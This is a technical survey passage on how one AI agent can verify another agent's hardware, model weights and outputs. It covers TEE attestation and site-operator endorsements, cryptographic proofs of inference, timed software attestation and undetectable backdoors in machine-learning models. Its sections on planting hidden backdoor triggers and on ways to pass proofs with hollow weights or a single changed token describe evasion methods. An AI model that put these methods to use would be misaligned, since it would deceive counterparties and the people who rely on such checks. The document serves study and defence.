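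This division of labour is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The company mainly fears a rogue administrator or an intruder with remote control of the host, and physical security is the provider's job. The Ritual employee says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Anyone fitting a device to a running server there would need help, and several people would probably notice. The customer can also sue under its contract.

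None of this helps A if B's owner holds the machine, which is the usual arrangement between rivals because each would rather run its own agent on its own hardware. Chuang and colleagues find the same mismatch in practice, where manufacturers leave physical security to the operator while many projects use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. The 2021 paper is a fair defence against the charge that Intel hid the limit, but it doesn't make an attestation from a machine B's owner holds any more informative.

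Flashbots, which runs BuilderNet and other services in TEEs, calls the problem the physical-access gap in its blog post *Mind the Gap*. An attestation quote identifies the processor model, the firmware and the software that the machine loaded, but not the building it is in. In a workshop paper of the same name, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue that TEE users have trusted the data centre all along, and that this trust should become explicit and verifiable.

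So A needs to know who has custody of B's machine, and must assume that this party keeps B's owner and everyone else away from the memory. A still has to trust the manufacturer, but that trust covers less than A might have thought, so A also has to trust the site operator.

According to the Ritual employee's post, attestations from Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Microsoft's Azure include a signature that ties the machine to the provider. Attestations from Google's TDX machines had no such signature at the time, although Google was reportedly working on one. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine at home and get an attestation that looked like one from Google's cloud.

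### Endorsements from the site operator

Intel's proposed repair is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots describes the process:

1. The site operator keeps an inventory of the permanent identifiers of its processors.
2. When a machine first starts, it generates an identifier for itself, and Intel signs a record linking this identifier to the processors inside.
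3. The operator checks the record against its inventory and signs an endorsement for the machine's identifier.
4. A receives the endorsement along with B's quote, and checks that both refer to the same machine.

A stolen signing key can defeat this check only if it comes from a machine that a data centre has endorsed. As Sakurai explains, the manufacturer's certificate binds each key to the machine it came from. If B's owner extracts a key from a server at home, every quote signed with that key traces back to that server, which no data centre has endorsed.

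An attacker could steal an endorsed machine. Flashbots notes that a stolen machine keeps its identifier unless somebody resets it, so it can go on producing attestations that appear to come from the data centre. A corrupt operator could also hand over endorsed machines on purpose. Alternatively, an attacker could extract the key before the machine reaches the data centre. To guard against that, Sakurai suggests that operators reset a machine's keys and identifiers when they install it.

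POE is now slightly more than a proposal. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft specification from Intel dated 23 July, lists open-source tools for generating endorsements and checking them, so the Ritual employee's complaint that Intel hadn't shipped any was out of date by then. Under the draft, A decides which signers to trust. The draft has no mechanism for revoking a single endorsement. It recommends that operators keep endorsements short-lived, but Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. If a machine leaves the building in the first year and nobody resets it, A could go on accepting its endorsement for another four years.

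POE covers only Intel's processors. AMD has a signing key that ties a report to a cloud provider, but Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, doubts that AMD's documents allow other organisations to use it. Sakurai therefore proposes TEE Anchor, in which any organisation can sign certificates for its own Intel, AMD or Arm machines. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests with Intel attestations. The Arm version ran only on an emulator, because no suitable Arm hardware was available.

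### A registry, a TPM and closed doors

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance jointly maintain a signed registry of machines and their locations to avoid depending on each operator's word. A new entry requires a majority vote. In the first of three planned levels, people confirm in person that a machine is where its operator claims. The Ritual employee reports that only this level was working, and that inspecting processors one at a time doesn't scale. With the registry, A has to trust a group of witnesses who saw the machine on a particular day, rather than one operator.

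Another design, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties B's quote to a TPM that the site operator has certified. Its stronger form also measures the hypervisor, which POE does not. This addresses the separate risk of someone running malicious host software on a properly endorsed machine. Flashbots, which helped develop it, concedes that it needs hardware features that many cloud providers don't offer. Sakurai objects that it also exposes the verifier to attacks on TPMs, some of which need no physical access.

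The quickest response was to restrict who may join. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a reply to the attacks either already required more than a valid attestation to join or added such a requirement afterwards. Secret Network now lets machines hosted on Azure join without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature serves as the endorsement. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. An agent could likewise accept quotes only from processors on a list, but someone has to compile the list, and a stranger like B won't be on it.

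None of these measures fixes the memory encryption. Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop an observer from recognising repeated ciphertext. In September 2026 Sakurai judged that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026". Chuang and colleagues think large-scale memory encryption without repeated ciphertext needs further research.

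A guarded building doesn't stop every attack either. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. Milan is the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. A should therefore be wary of quotes from Milan machines even if it trusts the people who guard them.

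### Choosing an operator that rivals can accept

An endorsement is useful to A only if the operator is independent of B's owner. If B belongs to a large cloud company and runs in that company's own data centre, even a truthful endorsement names the party that A distrusts. Both agents could instead run at a site that neither owner controls, but the site's operator would then have the physical access that both owners gave up. The operator could use that access against either owner, on its own initiative or because the other owner bribed it.

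Using several operators reduces the risk to integrity (the program ran correctly) but increases the risk to confidentiality (nobody read its secrets), a distinction the Ritual employee makes. If several operators run the same program on the same inputs, a single honest one will expose a false result because its output will differ. But if each of them holds the same secret, any dishonest operator can leak it.

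Suppose that each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest or of letting an attacker in, independently of the others:

| Operators | All are compromised, so a false result can pass | At least one is compromised, so the secret can leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | about 0.01% | 14% |
| 5 | about 0.00003% | 23% |

The middle column is too optimistic if the operators share a weakness. They may all use the same model of processor, or answer to the same government, which could order them to cooperate and keep quiet about it. Comparing outputs also requires a program that gives the same output on every machine, and a language model that picks its words at random won't do that unless the operators all use the same random numbers.

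Secret Network illustrates the right-hand column. Its validators, the machines that run the network, all shared one master key, which each kept inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node and used it to obtain the master key, without needing a forged quote. This broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

Secure multiparty computation can fix the confidentiality problem. It splits a secret into shares that are useless individually, and the operators compute on the shares without combining them. This slows computation and requires much more network traffic, which is a heavy burden for something as large as a language model.

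A and B can get some of the benefit with less overhead by handling the release of credits separately from the private data. Several operators could each run the short program that decides whether to release B's credits, and the credits would move only if all of them signed. A's dataset and B's prompts would stay with as few operators as possible. An attacker would have to compromise every operator to release the credits wrongly, but any one operator could block the exchange by refusing to sign.

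## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) would let A check B's output without trusting B's hardware or the people who guard it. B publishes a short commitment to its model's weights. It sends a proof with each output, showing that a model with those weights computed the output from the given input. A can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

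Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, and succinct if it is short and quick to check. A zkSNARK is a proof that has both properties and that B can send in a single message. Unlike the proofs that DUPOC looks for, a zkSNARK isn't a chain of logical steps. It is sound in the sense that a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted.

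### The network as a list of equations

Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition. Suppose one artificial neuron has weights 3, 1, 4 and 2 and receives inputs 2, 5, 1 and 4. It computes 3·2 + 1·5 + 4·1 + 2·4 = 23, which is an equation that a proof system can handle. The next step might be to divide by 4 and round down, giving 5. Rounding is neither addition nor multiplication, so the system writes this step as 23 = 4q + r, where q is the result and r is the remainder.

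That equation alone is too weak. It also holds for q = 2 and r = 15, so a cheating B could claim that the result was 2. The system also has to require r to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Even then B can cheat, because proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so they drop multiples of the prime. Modulo 101, 4·31 = 124 counts as 23, so B could claim a result of 31 with no remainder. The constraints therefore have to limit q as well.

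Sable, a system for proving the outputs of open models (Solberg, 2026), does its arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime because small numbers are fast to handle. Solberg warns that an equation that holds modulo the prime but not for ordinary integers "lets a prover change the computation and still pass". The sums inside a large model come close to the size of this prime, so Solberg had to prove bounds for every kind of step.

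Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once, so Sable and most other systems prove that an integer version of the model produced the output. Sable's integer version picks the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions. If B normally runs the original, the proof covers only a close approximation of B's model. A and B can get around this by agreeing that the integer version is B's decision procedure, though this somewhat reduces quality.

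### Commit, run, prove, check

1. B arranges the weights in a tree of hashes, like the one behind a transparency log, and publishes the root. It first stretches the list of weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes a large share of the entries. A few random checks then expose a substitution.
2. B runs the model and keeps the intermediate values.
3. B computes a proof that the weights, the intermediate values, the input and the output satisfy all the constraints.
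4. A checks the proof against the commitment, the input, the output and the model's public architecture (its layout without the weights).

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work. In this scheme, A also checks the model's identity by comparing the commitment with the one announced for the model. If the model is open, A can recompute the commitment itself, at least in Sable, but if the model is secret, A learns only that every proof uses the same weights.

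The proof does not require the committed weights to be any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines the check so that A accepts exactly when some weights fit the commitment and make the declared architecture produce this output. Its attack uses weights that are trivial to compute with. A provider could commit to such weights, advertise a large model and still send valid proofs.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that is now the leading system for large models. The table compares it with Sable, using figures from Solberg and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

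| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 32 billion |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
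| Hides the weights | yes | no |

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, after which the commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests. It reaches its top speed only when it proves requests in batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 takes under four minutes, while a single request is proved at about 17 tokens a second. A would therefore wait about a minute for a proof covering 1,024 tokens.

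Progress has been quick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, whereas a TEE adds perhaps a third. Other designs can produce shorter proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to check, but B would have needed six and a half minutes to make it.

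By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. That is enough if B's model ends its deliberation with "cooperate" or "defect". An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Solberg, who is comparing FlashProve with a competing system, points out that it doesn't check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as a complete one.

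### A sum-check with numbers

Many of these systems rely on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. It lets B convince A that a long sum is correct without A adding it up. In its original form, A and B exchange messages, and A picks random numbers as they go.

We can number the four positions of the neuron above by two bits x and y, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The weights 3, 1, 4, 2 fit the formula w(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y, and the inputs 2, 5, 1, 4 fit v(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y. (Every list of four numbers has such a formula, usually with an xy term.) B claims that the products w·v at the four positions add up to 23. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

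1. B adds up the products over y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the resulting polynomial, 11 + 3x − 2x². A checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 23. They are 11 and 12.
2. A picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 7, and puts it in for x. This gives 11 + 21 − 98 = −66, or 35 modulo 101. B now has to show that the products with x = 7 add up to 35.
3. B sends the product for x = 7 with y open, −50 + 40y − 6y². A checks the values at 0 and 1, which are −50 and −16. They add up to −66, so this is right too.
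4. A picks another random number, say 4, and puts it in for y, which gives 14. It works out w(7, 4) = 2 and v(7, 4) = 7 from the formulas. Their product is 14, and A accepts.

Suppose B claims that the sum is 24. The true polynomial would fail the first check, so B sends 11 + 4x − 2x² instead, whose values 11 and 13 add up to 24. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than two of the 101 possible numbers. At A's random number, 7, the false polynomial gives −59 instead of the correct −66, so B now has another false claim to defend. B might send −50 + 47y − 6y², which passes the next check. At y = 4 that polynomial gives 42, but A calculates 14 and rejects B's claim.

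A fails to detect B's lie only if one of A's numbers is a point where a false polynomial and the true one agree. The chance of this is at most 2 in 101 per round, or about 4% over both rounds. Sable draws its random numbers for this part of the proof from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, which makes the chance negligible. The protocol needs only 20 rounds for a sum of a million terms.

In a real network, each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs. A doesn't know v(7, 4) for a middle layer, so that value becomes a claim about the previous layer, and A and B work backwards until they reach the prompt.

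This protocol only requires A to trust that B can't predict A's random numbers and that A's own arithmetic is correct. No amount of computing power helps B cheat, and the protocol doesn't depend on any unproved mathematical conjecture. But this holds only if A can use the weights to compute the last value of w. If the weights are secret, B has to supply that value from the commitment, and A then relies on the cryptography behind the commitment.

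### When a hash replaces A's random numbers

An interactive proof convinces only the party that picked the random numbers. Anyone who reads the exchange afterwards can't tell whether A, the verifier, gave the numbers to B, the prover, beforehand. B would also have to repeat the exchange for every new partner.

The Fiat–Shamir method, from 1986, removes the interaction. B computes each "random" number itself, as a hash of the statement and everything it has sent so far. B must fix each message before it learns the resulting number, so it shouldn't be able to tailor the message to the number. But it can retry as often as it likes. In the example with 101 numbers, a few dozen attempts would probably be enough to cheat. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, which is too small for retrying to work.

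That calculation treats the hash as a random function, but no real hash is one. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that this difference makes insecure, but all of them had been deliberately designed to be insecure. *How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) breaks a standard proof system of the layer-by-layer kind described above. The attack works because a hash is itself a computation, so the program being proved can include it. Roughly, the program computes the challenge in advance, and B arranges for the error to be zero at that number.

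Replacing the hash doesn't help, because the attack can be adapted to any hash function. However, the attacker needs some control over how the program is written. For any program and any output, the paper constructs a second program that computes the same function but lets B "prove" the chosen output, true or false. Testing the second program would never reveal a problem. A should therefore write the constraints itself or get them from someone other than B's owner. It isn't clear how much this protects A when B still picks the weights, since the paper doesn't include an attack on a proof of language-model inference.

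Because A and B are both online, A can send its own random numbers instead of relying on Fiat–Shamir, as long as nobody else needs convincing. The available systems would need some rebuilding to support this.

### Hash functions, set-ups and software

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, score proofs of inference as requiring zero trusted parties, only mathematics. This is fair as a count of parties for some systems, but A accepts a good deal more than arithmetic. (Their verdict that such proofs are out of reach for large models predates FlashProve.)

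A hash commitment to a model's weights is binding only if nobody can find two sets of weights with the same hash. Systems built on elliptic curves rely instead on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, while no such attack is known for the hashes FlashProve uses.

Some systems also need a trusted set-up. *TensorCommitments* (2026) requires a public string of about 80 MB, which somebody must generate first. The makers of such a string usually derive it from a secret number, which they must then destroy because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. If many people each contribute part of the secret, one honest contributor is enough to prevent this. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of the DeepSeek model that needs no such set-up but does use Fiat–Shamir.

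Finally, the constraints have to describe the model that A has in mind, and the checking software has to enforce them. If the constraints omitted a limit on r or q, false outputs could pass even with sound cryptography. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's soundness in Lean and also wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. This verifier, the slower of the two, provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and it agreed with the faster one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and somebody has to read the Lean statements to check. The program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there might leak B's weights, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

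### Proofs of only part of the computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid both the integer version and the computation a full proof requires by proving a random sample of the work, with a tolerance for floating-point rounding. Under the default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens and always pass. Song argues that these thresholds suit realistic ways of saving money, such as secretly serving a smaller model, because these make nearly all of the computation incorrect.

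B's owner isn't trying to save computing time. Changing "cooperate" to "defect" alters one token, and Song lists such small changes among the things the system doesn't protect against.

Rerunning a sample of past interactions has the same limitation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) bounds how far an agent that passes n such checks can depart from its declared model. After 100 passes, A can be 95% confident that B departs from it in at most about 3% of interactions, which still leaves room for the single departure that B's owner needs.

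### What A still doesn't know after a valid proof

Suppose B sends a full proof that its committed model, given the record of the negotiation, produced the word "cooperate". B may have run the model on a hundred versions of the prompt, got "defect" from most of them, and proved only the answer it wanted. A can prevent this by fixing the whole input in advance. If the model samples at random, A also needs to influence the random seed. Sable, for example, derives the seed from a number the client supplies.

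Like an audit log, the proof doesn't show what else B's owner runs, which could include a ten-line script that ignores the word "cooperate" and sends junk. Song says such a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but not which processor did what. To close this gap, whoever holds the credits has to check the proof and release them only if it is valid. An escrow service could do that, but A would have to trust it, though neither agent would need to reveal its weights to it.

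Like an attestation, a proof does not constrain what B does later. A can demand a new proof for every decision, but B may fail to send one.

Like attestation, these proofs also leave an agent's tools uncovered. Zhou gives the example of BAID, which ties an agent's identity to a commitment to its program. That commitment stays the same when the agent acquires a new tool.

### Backdoors that an inspection of the weights can't find

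The commitment makes testing more useful. A could send B a thousand invented situations, B could answer each with a proof, and A would know that the model it tested is the one that will make B's decision in the exchange. Constantin mentions a similar use for outside evaluators, who could confirm that a company serves the model they examined. Even if B also handed over the weights, A might still be unable to predict what B will do in the exchange, because whoever trained the model may have planted a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger.

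*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) gives two constructions. In the simpler one, the trainer takes an honest classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes, and adds a check that reads some unimportant bits of the input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the opposite answer; otherwise it behaves as before. Anyone who found an input that exposes the difference would have forged a signature, so if signatures are secure, no feasible amount of testing will find one. This works for any classifier, but somebody who reads the code will notice the signature check.

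The second construction stays hidden even from someone who reads the network's parameters. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer. Unit i in that layer computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) for an input x, with gᵢ and bᵢ drawn at random. Training only sets how much each unit counts towards the answer.

1. An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution.
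2. A dishonest one picks a secret direction and draws them from a distribution that looks normal but clusters in thin parallel layers across that direction.
3. The spacing of the layers is such that a small secret shift of the input moves every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, all the units change sign, and so does the answer.

The trainer can thus flip the answer for almost any input. If a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, nobody without the secret can efficiently tell the clustered vectors from properly sampled ones, even with the complete network and all the training data. The problem is hard if lattice problems are hard, which much of post-quantum encryption also assumes. The dishonest trainer uses genuine data and the correct training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and her co-authors therefore suggest that the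 client should help choose the randomness and demand a proof that the training used it.

The second theorem covers only small networks with fixed random features, so it doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a transformer from everyone else who has its weights. It also doesn't show that backdoors in general are undetectable, since most real attackers don't use constructions that are proven undetectable. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and language models, but with stronger assumptions. For deep networks, their result requires the trainer to have scrambled the model with cryptographic obfuscation that is still far too slow for large programs.

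A valid proof of inference does not protect against such a backdoor. If B's model has one and B's owner can insert the trigger into the input, the committed weights will produce "defect", and B can prove that they did.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In the 2024 paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the right answer to every input x is 3x modulo 101, and the model gets this right except at x = 20, where its trainer has made it answer 0. A user who wants the answer for 20 can work it out from the model's answers to other inputs.

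1. The user picks a random number, say 33, and asks the model about 20 + 33 = 53. The answer is 159, or 58 modulo 101.
2. The user asks about 33 and gets 99.
3. The user subtracts. 58 − 99 = −41, or 60 modulo 101, which is the right answer for 20.

Each question on its own is random, so it has only a 1 in 101 chance of hitting the bad input. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The paper extends this procedure to cases where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. It also gives a way to clean the whole model at once when a few wave patterns largely determine the function.

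The method works only for tasks where the user knows that the correct answers follow a pattern of this kind, even without knowing the answers themselves. Nobody knows of such a pattern for whether a negotiating agent should give up its owner's computing credits.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu study a defender who only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, without clearing the model in advance. If the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples, and also for small decision trees. For programs in general, they show that no efficient defence exists if the kind of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues rely on is possible.

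## Checking a machine without secrets or trusted hardware

A proof of inference can show that B's model answered "cooperate", but it can't rule out a script on B's machine that ignores the answer. To rule that out, A would have to know everything on the machine. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) shows how a verifier can learn this using a random challenge and an accurate clock. The machine needs no secret key or trusted chip, and the guarantee holds however much computing power the adversary has. If the machine passes, its memory and registers contain exactly what the verifier chose to put there.

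### Timing a checksum

Checking a machine without secrets or trusted hardware builds on an older idea called software-based attestation. The verifier sends a device a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum, a short value that depends on the challenge and the contents of the device's memory. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can compute the correct checksum too. Malware can still produce the correct checksum if it keeps a copy of whatever it replaced and reads the copy when the computation calls for the original. But redirecting those reads takes extra instructions, so the checksum arrives late.

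An early scheme, SWATT, reads memory in an unpredictable order, which forces malware to check every read. It covers the whole memory, which takes too long on large machines, according to *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022). *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme that covers only a small checking program. Once that program has passed the timed test, it hashes the software the verifier wants to run, then starts it. On Linux, a detector built this way found every publicly known rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system) for the kernel version used in the test.

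Pioneer works only if the verifier knows the exact processor, clock speed and memory delay, and if nobody has made the processor run faster than its rating. The device also must not contact other machines during the test, because a faster computer could calculate the answer for it. *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial v7* calls this assumption "adversarial silence".

Even under these conditions, checking for a late answer reliably detects malware only if nobody can write a faster checksum program. An attacker who finds one can use the time saved to redirect reads. Seshadri and colleagues used simple instructions that are hard to speed up, but they say it is an open problem to prove that their program is the fastest possible.

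Verifiers also have to allow some extra time, since caches and clocks make running times vary even on an uncompromised machine. Gligor and Woo put the usual allowance at 0.2 to 2.6% of the running time. In a ten-minute test on a 1 GHz processor, a 1% allowance is enough time for billions of instructions.

### A calculation with a proved minimum

To close these gaps, Gligor and Woo needed a calculation whose exact minimum time and memory they could prove. Most results in complexity theory only describe how the time grows, for instance in proportion to the amount of memory, so they don't rule out an attacker's program that runs twice as fast.

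An exact minimum requires an exact description of the computer. Gligor and Woo use the concrete Word Random Access Machine, or cWRAM. This model has numbered memory cells that each hold one word (a fixed number of bits, such as 32), and a few registers inside the processor. Each instruction has at most two inputs and takes one unit of time. The model includes the integer, logic, shift and branching instructions of real processors, as well as interrupts and input/output. It leaves out floating-point instructions, which are slower than integer ones for this calculation.

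The calculation treats the words in memory as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a random number x. Horner's rule does this by repeatedly multiplying by x and adding the next coefficient. Gligor and Woo prove that in the cWRAM no program can improve on Horner's rule when both time and memory are at their minimum.

Suppose that a device has room for just four words besides its checksum program, and that the verifier fills them with 3, 5, 2 and 7. The checksum is 3x³ + 5x² + 2x + 7 modulo 101. The verifier sends x = 10, and the device starts from 3:

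1. 3·10 + 5 = 35
2. 35·10 + 2 = 352, or 49 modulo 101
3. 49·10 + 7 = 497, or 93 modulo 101

Each round takes six instructions: multiply, reduce modulo 101, add, reduce again, and two that control the loop. The verifier therefore expects 93 after 18 steps.

Suppose a hidden program occupies the third word, which now holds 60 instead of 2. If the device uses the 60, it gets 67, and the verifier rejects the answer. To get 93, it has to substitute 2 when the loop reaches the third word. Checking for that word adds at least one instruction to each round, so computing the answer takes at least 21 steps.

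The device could save time by writing out the three rounds one after another instead of using a loop. Without loop control, it finishes in 12 steps, which leaves plenty of time to substitute the 2. But the program now has 12 instructions instead of six, and because every word of memory is already full, the extra six would overwrite more of the content that the checksum covers. The verifier has to fill all of the memory because a device with a little to spare would have room for the extra instructions and would pass.

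### The full construction

The real checksum also has to fill the processor's registers, since a hidden program could work from those. The verifier sends x and k further random numbers, r₀ to rₖ₋₁, with k large enough that no general-purpose register stays free. For memory words v₀ to v_d, the device calculates

H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ)·xⁱ modulo p, where sᵢ = Σ rⱼ·(i + 1)ʲ modulo p.

Here p is a large prime and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The device computes a different sᵢ for each word from the same k random numbers. If the verifier instead sent a separate random number for each word, the numbers wouldn't all fit in one message, and the device could start calculating before the last ones arrived.

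According to the main theorem, the calculation needs k + 22 words of working storage and (6k − 4)·6d steps. An adversary has at most a 3/p chance of reducing either number without raising the other, where p is about two billion for 32-bit words.

The published number of steps looks too high. Calculating each sᵢ takes 6(k − 1) steps, combining it with the memory word takes two, and the main loop takes six, which adds up to about (6k + 2)·d. The lower bound can hold only with this smaller number. When k is 64, a verifier that used the published number as its deadline would give a cheating device nearly six times as long as an honest one needs.

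Malware could also use an interrupt to take control after the test. The verifier's start-up code therefore turns interrupts off, and the checksum covers the registers that show whether they are off, so skipping that code changes the checksum.

Disk controllers, network cards and similar parts have their own processors and memory, where malware can survive a restart. The verifier tests them all at once, because otherwise an untested part could reinfect one that had already passed. It also adjusts the calculations so that they finish together, since a part that finished early could help another. With 16 such devices and 32-bit words, malware has less than a 2⁻²³ chance (about one in eight million) of surviving one test, and less than a 2⁻⁴⁶ chance of surviving two. An ordinary hash then covers the few bits of each word that the polynomial leaves out.

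Gligor and Woo timed the calculation on a small computer with a 1 GHz ARM processor and 512 MB of memory. Evaluating an ordinary polynomial over the whole memory took 11.7 seconds. With k = 4 the time rose to 67.8 seconds, and with k = 64 to about 700 seconds. Pioneer's checksum had taken 745 to 768 seconds on the same hardware. These timings show the calculation is practical on a small machine, but they didn't include a test of the complete protocol against an attacker.

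At the same speed, 64 GB would take one processor about a day. Each step depends on the one before, so instructions that do many calculations in parallel don't help. Gligor and Woo divide large memories into segments, which several processors can share, and test the segments in random order. According to their conference slides, testing each segment takes much less time than sending a message to a remote helper and getting a reply.

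### What A would need inside B's data centre

Gligor and Woo have in mind a user who wants to rid their own computer of malware. B's owner controls the building and may be the adversary, which makes every assumption harder to meet.

The verifier has to be trustworthy and very close to the machine. Gligor and Woo envisage a device on the main system bus with direct access to the machine's memory. B's owner may refuse to install one because it could also read B's secrets. If the owner agrees, A has to trust that nobody in the building tampers with it. A verifier on A's premises would avoid that, but its messages would pass through B's network card, which is one of the parts under test. Internet delays also vary, and a variation of one millisecond is enough time for a million steps at 1 GHz.

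The verifier also needs an exact specification of every processor and controller, including its memory and speed. An AI server has many of these, and their makers don't publish all the details. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the instruction format of Nvidia's A100 GPU. Even a perfect specification of a hardware model may not describe B's machine, because B's owner can fit a faster processor or add memory that A doesn't know about. Gligor and Woo don't test GPUs, because malware there doesn't survive a power cut. That makes sense for a user removing malware, but B's owner can load new software onto the GPUs afterwards.

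True random numbers are the easiest requirement to meet, because anyone can buy a quantum device that generates them. But if the generator is with the verifier in B's building, B's owner may tamper with it. If A sends the numbers over a network, B's machines must not read them early. A could encrypt them, but then the verifier needs a secret key, which the scheme is supposed to avoid.

Finally, the machine must get no quick help from outside. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting it to the verifier by a single cable. That works for one computer on a desk, but AI data centres link thousands of processors so that they can share work quickly. Monitoring even the outer boundary of a cluster is a large job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information in or out, but those taps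 wouldn't stop one machine in the cluster from helping another.

If A could meet all these conditions, it would know exactly what B's machine contained when the approved program started. This would answer the execution question for that moment more fully than a TEE quote does, because it would rule out a second program on the same machine. It wouldn't show what the machine will contain during the exchange, or what the approved program will do.

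### Using up B's spare computing power

The LessWrong thread about how AIs could see each other's source code contains an informal proposal for checking B while it runs. Suppose B's machine can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program needs 60. A could make B use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input with a given hash. That would leave no processor time for a hidden program.

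A has to know that B can do no more than 100 units of computation, but correct answers show only that B can do at least that much. A commenter objects that B could pretend to be slower than it is by using its hardware badly, or could solve the puzzles with a faster method that A doesn't know about. If B can really do 110 units, it has ten left for other computation. The commenter also asks how A would persuade B to run such demanding code.

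Gligor and Woo proved that no faster method exists for their polynomial in the cWRAM. Nobody has a comparable proof for hash puzzles. Concealed hardware defeats both approaches, because the theorem also assumes the specification is accurate. The puzzles have a further weakness in the exchange between A and B, because a script that sends junk needs almost no computing power. A would have to account for practically all of B's capacity to rule one out.

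### Timing and memory tests on AI chips

Researchers have tried both timing and memory-filling on the GPUs that run AI models. Ivanov and colleagues built a timed checksum for the A100 that occupies all 108 of its multiprocessors and all their registers. It took 0.4941 seconds on average. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to its 428-instruction loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above the alarm threshold of 0.4964.

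This precise result comes from a simplified version without the self-modifying code needed to catch an attacker who runs an altered checksum program while reading from an untouched copy. With that code, the checksum used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which leaves an attacker room to add instructions. The researchers think Nvidia could do better with its knowledge of the hardware. Their verifier also runs in an SGX enclave on the same computer, so A would again depend on Intel and on whoever has custody of the machine.

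*ShadowScope* (2025) compares a GPU's timing and memory use with records of an approved run. It detected four kinds of attack with high accuracy, but its software version gets its measurements from Nvidia's profiling tool, which A would also have to trust.

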